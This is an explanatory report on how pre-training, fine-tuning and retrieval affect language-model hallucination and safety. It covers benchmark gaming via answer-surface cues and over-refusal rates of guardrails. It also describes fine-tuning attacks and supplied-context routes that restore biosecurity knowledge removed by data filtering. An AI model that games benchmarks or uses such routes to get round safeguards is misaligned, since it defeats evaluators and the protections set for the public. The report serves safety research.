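# Pre-training, fine-tuning and knowledge bases as controls on the safety and accuracy of language models

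## The three methods, and what safety and veracity mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Developers build one by training a neural network on an enormous collection of writing, and it can then summarise, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. It can also state a wrong drug dose in fluent prose or explain how to hurt somebody. There are three ways to adapt a model to a specialist field such as medicine or law. The first is pre-training, the initial and largest stage of training, where the choice of text shapes what the model learns. The second is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The third is to leave the model unchanged and connect it to a knowledge base, a collection of documents or structured facts that software searches when a question comes in.

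Developers also use these methods to keep harmful or false answers from reaching users. These are separate problems, because many false answers are harmless and a true answer can do great harm, such as telling someone who intends to poison a person the lethal dose of a drug. A method that fixes one problem may have no effect on the other or make it worse.

### How a model produces an answer

A hospital might want a model to answer its nurses' questions about drug doses. When a nurse types a question, software first splits the text into tokens, short strings of characters that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while the name of a rare drug may be split into four or five. From this sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The maximum daily dose is", the token "40" might get a high probability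 and "banana" almost none. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the network. A large model has many billions of them. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next in the training text, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, training stops and the weights stay fixed. The weights don't store drug doses in a table that a pharmacist could open and correct.

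A model can also draw on the text in its context window, which limits how many tokens it can take into account at once. The window has to hold the nurse's question, any standing instructions from the developer, any documents that software has added, and the answer so far. This text affects the answer without changing the model's weights, and its effect ends when the text is removed.

### What each method changes

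In pre-training, the hospital would change the text from which the model learns its weights. It could include pharmacology textbooks and leave out forums where people share unverified dosing advice. Few hospitals could afford this, since training a large model from scratch costs millions of dollars. The result would still be only a base model, which continues text and has not yet learned to follow instructions. It may continue a nurse's question with an answer or with four more questions, as on an exam paper, since both are plausible continuations. A cheaper variant is continued pre-training, in which the developer takes an existing base model and resumes next-token training on plain text from one field.

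Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples that pair a prompt with the answer a good assistant would give. The computation is much the same as in pre-training, but the data are different. Training makes the model more likely to reproduce each answer token by token. The hospital's pharmacists might write a few thousand such pairs, always giving the unit and always warning about weak kidneys. The model learns manner as well as content, so examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request teach it to refuse similar ones. A developer can update all the weights or use low-rank adaptation to train only a small add-on to them.

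Training on preferences or rewards suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can describe. The model produces several answers to one prompt, a person marks the best one, and training makes similar answers more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used this method, after supervised fine-tuning, to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A reward can also come from a program, such as one that checks a dose against a list. The risk is that the model learns whatever the judges happened to reward. If the pharmacists tend to prefer confident answers, training will favour confidence even when it is unjustified.

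Published papers use the names of these stages less consistently than this outline suggests. In *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations*, Medeiros Neto, Barros and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 works and found that some researchers claimed to have pre-trained a model when they had updated the weights of one that was already pre-trained. The review counts any such update as fine-tuning, which would include continued pre-training. So it helps to check what a medical team did to its model before comparing its results with anyone else's.

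With a knowledge base, the hospital changes only the model's input. Software searches the formulary, the hospital's list of approved drugs and doses, and places the matching passage in the context window next to the nurse's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If a recommended dose changes, a pharmacist edits the document and the model can give the new figure the same day, without further training. But the model still generates its answer token by token, and nothing guarantees that it will reproduce a "40" from the passage correctly.

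Some knowledge bases hold structured entries instead of prose, such as a record for each drug with fields for its names, its maximum dose and the drugs it interacts with. To use one, software must work out that "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" belong to the same record. This kind of work is called "knowledge-base mapping", a term with no settled meaning. Here it covers both retrieving documents that match a question and linking words, in a question or in a model's own statement, to structured entries.

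### Veracity, groundedness, abstention and refusal

Suppose the correct maximum dose of a drug is 40 milligrams a day, but it is misprinted in the formulary as 400. The nurse asks for the maximum, the software retrieves the passage, and the model answers "400 milligrams". This answer is grounded, because the formulary supports it, so it would pass a check against the formulary. But it lacks veracity, because it is false, and it could kill a patient. If the model had instead answered "40 milligrams" from its training, the answer would have been true but ungrounded, and the same check would have flagged it.

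*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between hallucination, which is inconsistency with the training data or the input, and factuality, which is truth about the world. In one example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that answer was wrong, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, a model receives a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars. When the user asks where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The paper separates the two problems because their remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when unsure makes up less but does not gain knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply the missing fact.

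Other researchers also use "hallucination" for factual errors. This report follows that wider usage, in which a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Both Olympic answers are hallucinations in this sense. The wider definition is convenient, but it makes a "hallucination rate" hard to interpret unless we know whether the evaluators compared the answers with facts about the world, the training data or a document.

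Abstention and refusal both leave the user without an answer. "I have no reliable dose for that drug, please ask the pharmacist" is an abstention, because the model lacks the knowledge. "I can't help with that", in reply to someone who wants to poison a relative unnoticed, is a refusal, because an answer could do harm. The literature often treats the two as one. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer. In its scheme, a system scores whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is, and how well question and answer fit human values, and it withholds its answer entirely if any of those scores is zero. This is a sensible product design, but a hospital that measures abstention this way can't tell whether its model withheld a dose because it didn't know it or because it mistook a nurse's question for a poisoner's.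 Bang and colleagues use the word "refusal" for abstention in the name of one of their tests, NonExistentRefusal, which asks about things that do not exist and rewards a model for recognising that it has no information.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of answers, or of single statements within long answers, that are false or unsupported. Both measures are harder to interpret when models can abstain. For example, one model might answer all of 100 dose questions and get 80 right, while a more cautious model answers 60, gets 57 right and abstains on 40. The cautious model's accuracy over the whole set is 57%, against 80% for the first, but it gives 3 wrong doses instead of 20. Its hallucination rate is 3% of all the questions, or 5% of those it answered. A hospital would probably prefer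 the cautious model, although it would rank below the first on accuracy alone.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a second language model, given written instructions, to judge whether a response counts as an abstention. Saying "I don't know" counts, as does pointing out a fault in the question. A direct answer to the question as written, without enough caveats or expressed doubt, does not count, and the second model judges how much is enough.

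The best-known test of veracity, *TruthfulQA*, is narrower than its name suggests. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories including health and law, to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements that a model produces because people often write them. Examples include whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis and what happens if you smash a mirror. They tried their early questions on GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then added 380 untested questions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness as well. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, while a human participant scored 94%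 and 87%.

Larger models generally did worse in 2021, presumably because they had learned the common errors better. That trend has since ended. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later post from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and stresses that the test covers only a narrow part of truthfulness. These results don't directly show whether a model can give the correct dose of an uncommon antibiotic, about which no popular myth exists.

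Many researchers use a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which has a different problem in that the answers themselves can reveal which one is true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The test's creators responded with a version that offers just one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then fitted a basic classifier to six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false ones. Surface features reveal even more in two tests made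 for hallucination. In one of them, HaluEval QA, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

This means that fine-tuning could raise a score by teaching a model to sound like a debunker, but it does not prove that language models use such cues. Namjoo and colleagues concede that "no" is often the natural reply to a question about a myth, and when the benchmark's creators compared scores on their old and new versions, they found little sign that models had exploited the earlier weakness. The answer key also contains errors. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample in 2021, and Bang and colleagues add that the questions have since entered training data, so the test is saturated. A TruthfulQA score can help compare two versions of one model under the same conditions, but it is a poor estimate of how often that model will be wrong on a hospital ward.

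### How researchers measure safety

The basic measure of safety is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives an answer judged harmful. A model that refuses everything scores zero, so this rate means little without the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. The difficult cases are harmless requests that look harmful. For example, a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal may be treating a patient who has just overdosed. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) lists separate test sets: SORRY-Bench for harmful requests, OR-Bench for harmless ones that look toxic, and UnknownBench for questions a model lacks the knowledge to answer.

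*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software toolkit from the chip maker Nvidia, reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of harmful prompts unaided. With added checks on input and output, it blocked close to 99%, but also blocked 2% of helpful requests. That 2% would probably be higher in a hospital. The test used the harmful prompts with the highest harm scores in their source and helpful requests from an ordinary collection, so it included few cases like the nurse's.

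### Two senses of "guardrail"

A guardrail, in the narrow sense, is a filter separate from the model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes guardrails as systems that sit between users and a deployed model, inspect what passes between them, and block unsafe content or show a preset warning. One example is Llama Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. In the wide sense, a guardrail is any measure that keeps outputs within set limits. Rebedea and colleagues include both rails "embedded" in a model by training and programmable rails around it, and they advise developers to use the two together, especially for safety. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (2025) uses the word more broadly still, counting retrieval from a knowledge base as one component of its guardrail pipeline.

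The wide sense of "guardrail" is the useful one for comparing the three methods because it covers the hospital's choice of training text, its fine-tuning examples and its formulary. A filter in the narrow sense can also improve accuracy. Nvidia's toolkit includes a fact-checking rail that uses a language model to check whether an answer follows from the retrieved evidence. The two models that performed well at this were right about 80% of the time on a balanced set of supported and unsupported answers. The rail tests only groundedness, which is whether the evidence supports the answer, so it would let the misprinted 400 milligrams through even when working as intended.

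## What pre-training stores, and why it leaves factual errors

A base model gets nearly all its factual knowledge from pre-training, which scores the model only on how well it predicts text and never checks whether the text is true. The model can therefore learn a popular myth in the same way it learns that Paris is the capital of France.

### What the next-token loss rewards

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

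loss = −ln p(next token | all earlier tokens)

If a training document reads "The maximum daily dose is 40" and the model gives "40" a probability of 0.5, the loss on "40" is 0.69. The loss would be 4.61 at a probability of 0.01 and zero at a probability of 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its loss is the sum of their losses. Pre-training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the whole collection.

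Knowledge of grammar lowers a model's loss considerably, but the model can't use grammar to determine whether a drug's dose is 40 or 60. It can give the right number a high probability only if its weights carry information about that drug. The model therefore learns facts even though its training objective doesn't explicitly include them.

Suppose, though, that ten documents give the drug's maximum dose. Nine have the correct 40 and one has a misprint, 400. The average loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the model gives "40" a probability of 90% and "400" a probability of 10%. A model that gave the true dose 99% would be safer for patients, but its average loss would be 0.47, because its loss on the tenth document would be so high. If nine of the ten documents had the misprint, training would push the model towards 90% for the fatal dose. The popular myths in TruthfulQA get into models this way,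 and so does false medical text that somebody plants. A model may also learn that forums tend to give one figure and textbooks another, since that helps prediction, but the training text doesn't label which source is right.

### How the weights hold facts

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) argued that the feed-forward part works as a kind of memory, in which each unit responds to particular patterns in the text and, when it does, makes certain next tokens more likely.

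In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a single fact takes effect in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to its internal representation of "Space Needle", and it no longer gave the right answer. Next, they restored the original internal values one place at a time, leaving the rest noisy, to see which brought "Seattle" back. Restoring values in the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect.

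They then edited facts by changing one weight matrix in one such layer. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave the new location even when the prompt was rephrased, and it mostly kept its facts about other landmarks. Later work makes it look risky for a hospital to correct a wrong dose this way instead of retraining. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing where the noise test locates a fact is almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that editing methods often failed to change other facts that should change along with the edited one. A model with an edited daily dose could therefore still give the old number of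 tablets.

### Stored facts that a model cannot use

A model can also store a fact in its weights and still fail to give it when a user asks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, showed this using invented people, because nobody can control how often the web mentions real ones. They wrote biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, with details such as birth date, birth city, university and employer, and pre-trained small models on them. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

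When the training data contained only one biography of each person, the models could reproduce the text but answered few of the test questions, and neither larger models nor longer training solved the problem. When the data contained several biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order, the models answered almost all the questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that varied wording forces a model to attach the facts to the person's name, whereas a model trained on a single fixed text can attach each fact to the words that precede it. The wording therefore has to be varied before fine-tuning, since adding question-and-answer examples afterwards did not solve the problem for models trained on single biographies. Developers apply this lesson when they rewrite domain text synthetically.

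The order in which training text states a fact also matters. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that they could not answer questions that run from B to A. The pattern also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but given the parent it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. People write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother, but seldom the other way round. The next-token loss rewards prediction in the direction the text runs, so it does not require the weights to support the reverse. The same models could easily reverse a statement in their context window. A model trained on "drug A's antidote is B" may therefore be unable to tell a nurse what B is for, although it could answer if software added that sentence to its context.

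### Facts that few documents mention

How accurately a model answers a factual question also depends on how many pre-training documents contain the fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the pre-training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from about 25% on questions with around ten such documents to over 55% on questions with ten thousand. Because rare facts may be harder for other reasons, they also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell. Larger models did better, but the trend suggested that a model would have to be impractically large to close the gap through size alone.

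BLOOM is long out of date, and newer models answer far more such questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, which ask for obscure facts such as the years in which a nineteenth-century politician was vice president. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. The paper also reports scores that subtract a point for each wrong answer. These scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 28% of the questions wrongly, GPT-5 44%, Grok 4 47% and Claude Opus 4.5 30%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest correct answers but gave hardly more false ones than Gemini 3 Pro, because it left about a third of the questions unanswered.

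These scores show that strong models still get obscure facts wrong. They don't confirm Kandpal and colleagues' curve for those models, because the test doesn't record how often each fact occurs in the training text, and the developers haven't published that text.

### Why errors remain when every document is true

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that false documents in the training data can't be the only cause of false answers, because a model that predicts text well should make some false statements even if it has learned only from true ones.

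"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A model that predicts text should give sentences like this a reasonable probability, since people do write them. But if the model generates one, with a name, a restaurant and a day, it will almost certainly be false. Such facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets anyone work them out from other facts. In arithmetic, by contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing two numbers and apply it to a pair it has never seen, so there is no statistical reason for it to go wrong.

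Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the argument in a more general form. They ask how well the model could do an easier job, which is to sort statements into valid and false. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half are plausible false statements picked at random. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. One can turn any language model into a classifier for this test by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The model's rate of false output then obeys

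error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Calibration has a weaker meaning here, requiring only that the statements above the cut-off have about the same total probability under the model as in the training text. The difference between these two totals is δ.

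The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often a mistake appears in the test with how often it appears in the model's output. A false statement above the cut-off makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, which is at least twice as much. The other kind of mistake is a valid statement below the cut-off. If the model is calibrated, it gives the statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training text does. The valid ones can account for only a little of this total, because they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must go to false statements.

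For a person whose birthday the model has never seen, one date is correct and 364 are false, and the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all 365 dates. This misclassifies the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a model that picks one of the 365 dates at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

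### The singleton rate

To turn this into a rate for a whole type of fact, we need to know how many facts of that type are missing from the training text. We can't count them, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing gives a good estimate. The share of items in a sample that occur exactly once is close to the probability that the next item is not in the sample. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

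Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern somebody whose birthday the model has never seen. A calibrated base model gives dates for these people as readily as the training text does, and guesses right once in 365 times. So it will be wrong on about 20% of all birthday questions.

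When many facts, such as people's birthdays, appear only once in the training text, it is a sign that many others never appear there at all. The model's errors concern these missing facts rather than the ones that appear once, which it may well have memorised.

The exact theorem has correction terms. With N training statements, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

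For the 100 million birthday statements, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.0% minus δ. By the same theorem, some calibrated learning method would keep the error rate at or below 20.1%, so the estimate of 20% is close. The lower bound drops to 7.7% with a million statements and disappears with much smaller collections. For facts that the text always repeats, such as national capitals, the singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate, which fits the observation that models rarely get capitals wrong.

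Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They also weakened this relationship by deliberately miscalibrating the model. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, halved hallucination in some cases.

### What the argument assumes

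The original version by Kalai and Vempala assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that every document is true, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. It also assumes that the model generates text without being asked a question. The 2025 version adds questions and allows the training text to contain "I don't know". Real training text contains many errors, and people can write the same fact in many ways, but Kalai and colleagues expect both complications to raise the error rate. If they are right, a lower bound calculated without these complications should still mostly hold.

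The meaning of "fact" is more of a problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original framework defines truth only by what the source of the training text contains. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The bound therefore applies to real-world truth only for facts on which the source and the world agree.

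The most questionable assumption is that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that in science some unseen statements are much more plausible than others, and that under the original assumption no model could discover anything. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, varied the share of training facts that occurred only once, and scored the proposals against results published after the models' training data ended. Models trained with a larger share of one-off facts made more correct discoveries. The gaps in the data that produce hallucinations also leave room for correct guesses. The ratio of discoveries to falsehoods depends on how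 plausible the guesses are, and is one to one if each guess has a 50% chance of being true.

Drug doses are probably easier to infer than birthdays but harder than chemistry. A pharmacist can narrow down the dose of an unfamiliar antibiotic from related drugs, and a model may do the same, so the birthday figures would overstate its errors. Even so, a dose that is right half the time is useless on a ward. Staff at a specialist hospital also ask about rare drugs far more often than the training text mentions them, which would push the model's error rate above the level predicted from the singleton rate.

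### Why the bound leaves room for abstention

These results do not make hallucination inevitable, as both papers state. Kalai and colleagues give a trivial counterexample, a program that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood. The theorem still holds for this program, but δ is so large that the bound no longer implies any errors. For example, suppose the training text answers 90% of birthday questions and says "I don't know" to the other 10%. A model that always says "I don't know" then has a δ of 90%, and subtracting that from a singleton rate of 20% gives a lower bound below zero.

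So the bound is informative only for a model that stays calibrated, and pre-training tends to produce such models. If rescaling the probabilities of all the statements above the cut-off by a common factor would reduce δ, it would also reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has little miscalibration left. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve this, because a calibrated model says it only about as often as the text does. OpenAI's published plots for GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. Later training can thus teach a model to abstain where it would have guessed after pre-training alone, although tests that reward guessing discourage abstaining.

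Das and Srivastava prove that any model that keeps producing statements absent from its training text will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. The proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Even with more training text, miscalibration prevents this only if it stops the model from making such statements.

Abstention works only if the model is less confident about falsehoods than about facts, which may not be true even for facts it has seen. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles. The singleton argument doesn't explain this, because real references usually occur many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that the network stores titles less well than a database would. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study this possibility in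 an idealised case where a model has seen every fact but has limited memory for them. They find that the model uses that memory most efficiently by giving some falsehoods high confidence, rather than by forgetting some facts or abstaining on them.

In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show that a model that stores R bits of information per fact and recognises every true statement must also accept at least a fraction 2^−R of the false ones, provided that false candidates vastly outnumber facts. With ten bits per fact, that is at least one falsehood in 1,024, which amounts to many errors when there are so many candidates. A stricter confidence threshold reduces the number of falsehoods accepted but makes the model reject true statements as well, and no threshold removes the falsehoods entirely while the model still recognises a fixed share of the facts. Storing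 rules leaves less memory for facts, so a model could learn the general principles of pharmacology well and still confuse the doses of two drugs that it saw many times in training.

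## Selecting pre-training data to limit harmful knowledge and conduct

A gap in the training text can leave a model unreliable about a rare drug. Developers can also create gaps on purpose, for example to keep a model from learning how to make a virus spread more easily.

Removing knowledge this way differs from shaping conduct. Altering a virus requires precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a model that has never seen those documents probably can't supply them. But a model doesn't need rare facts to insult a patient or comply with a request it should refuse. Developers have tried to change such tendencies mainly by rewriting training text or adding more.

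### How a filtering pipeline works

The developer first defines the unwanted content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that know little about biological weapons. As a stand-in for this knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public test of related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself, and 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

The next step is a filter that takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from the papers, and searched about 410 million web documents for them. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set. In a trial on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless, which is unsurprising because the list includes ordinary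 hospital terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

A slower but more discriminating classifier can then check the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model for this on about 198,000 labelled examples. They had another model rewrite some of the scientific papers as lectures, exams and articles, because the same knowledge can appear on the web in these forms. They also set a cautious threshold, removing any document that scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the training computation.

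It is hard to tell in advance whether a classifier is good enough. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six methods at Anthropic for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their test documents but was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they combined it with a smaller, fine-tuned classifier. A model pre-trained on the text filtered this way scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from their test documents, which a language model had written. The small classifier alone gave better results.

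The only reliable way to check the effect of filtering is to train two models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and compare them. The developer replaces the removed documents with others, or repeats some of the remaining ones, so that both models train on the same amount of text. The developer then tests both models on the knowledge the filter was meant to remove and on general ability.

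### How well filtering removes knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter, which used the blocklist alone, removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a short final stage of higher-quality text. A weaker version added the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there.

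Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP-Bio test, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side and software compares the probabilities it gives to each answer. On that version, the unfiltered model scored 36%, while the filtered models scored 24% and 27%, about the same as guessing. Some of the filtered models' remaining multiple-choice score may therefore come from test-taking tricks.

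Filtering had little effect on other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the stronger filter lowered the score from 44.9% to 43.2%, and the weaker one lowered it to 44.8%. Averaged over four general tests, the model trained with the weaker filter scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the models retained harmless biology knowledge, but they left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the knowledge the filters targeted. A hospital would be most likely to notice a loss in those two subjects.

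The main advantage of filtering is that it is hard to undo. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP-Bio papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pre-training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training safeguard but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

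The computing barrier is still modest, since each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good training text. WMDP's creators estimate that making their datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

Filtering gave no protection when the information was in the model's input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and supplied each abstract with its question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well, so a search tool can restore the information that filtering removed. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, protected against this use of supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text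 together. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models when it is insufficient alone.

The same weakness could be useful in a model that stays on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, out of the weights and keep it in a database that only trusted users can reach. A hospital laboratory could then get an answer about a pathogen that an untrusted user could not.

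Chen and colleagues at Anthropic report that filtering cut harmful knowledge by 33% with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code or prose. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%; the 33% is the reduction in the part of the score above 25%, which is what guessing would give. The unfiltered model, which they describe only as medium-sized, scored so little above chance that the test can't show how much knowledge a leading model would lose. They did not test whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

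Some developers already filter their pre-training data, but outsiders can't judge how well it works. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pre-training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies reveal almost nothing about such work.

### Filtering single tokens

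If a newspaper article about growing vegetables indoors mentions salmonella in one sentence, a document filter must still keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. In one version, the model still reads an unwanted token, but training ignores the loss on it, so the model isn't trained to predict it. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

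Rathi and Radford removed medicine and tried to preserve biology because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, and about one thirtieth to match document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

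The filtered models still answered questions about health. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another fluently named cancer and heart disease as causes of dry lips. This is a success if the goal is to keep medical knowledge from a model, but a patient who trusted the answer would be worse off than with the unfiltered model. Removing knowledge limits what a model can reveal but also increases hallucination on that subject, unless later training teaches the model to decline such questions.

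Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model, which had never seen medical tokens, refused held-out medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model does better because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily have them refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

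It is uncertain whether any of this holds for leading models, which are far larger. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, which is encouraging, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages that slip through, or from examples in the input. Dual-use subjects may also have no clear boundary. Anthropic, describing an experimental alternative to filtering called GRAM, cautions that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

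### Text that shapes conduct

Research on models' conduct began with offensive language. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further training on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that prompts could still lead them to produce it. This raised the question of whether later training can ever make a model forget what it learned in pre-training.

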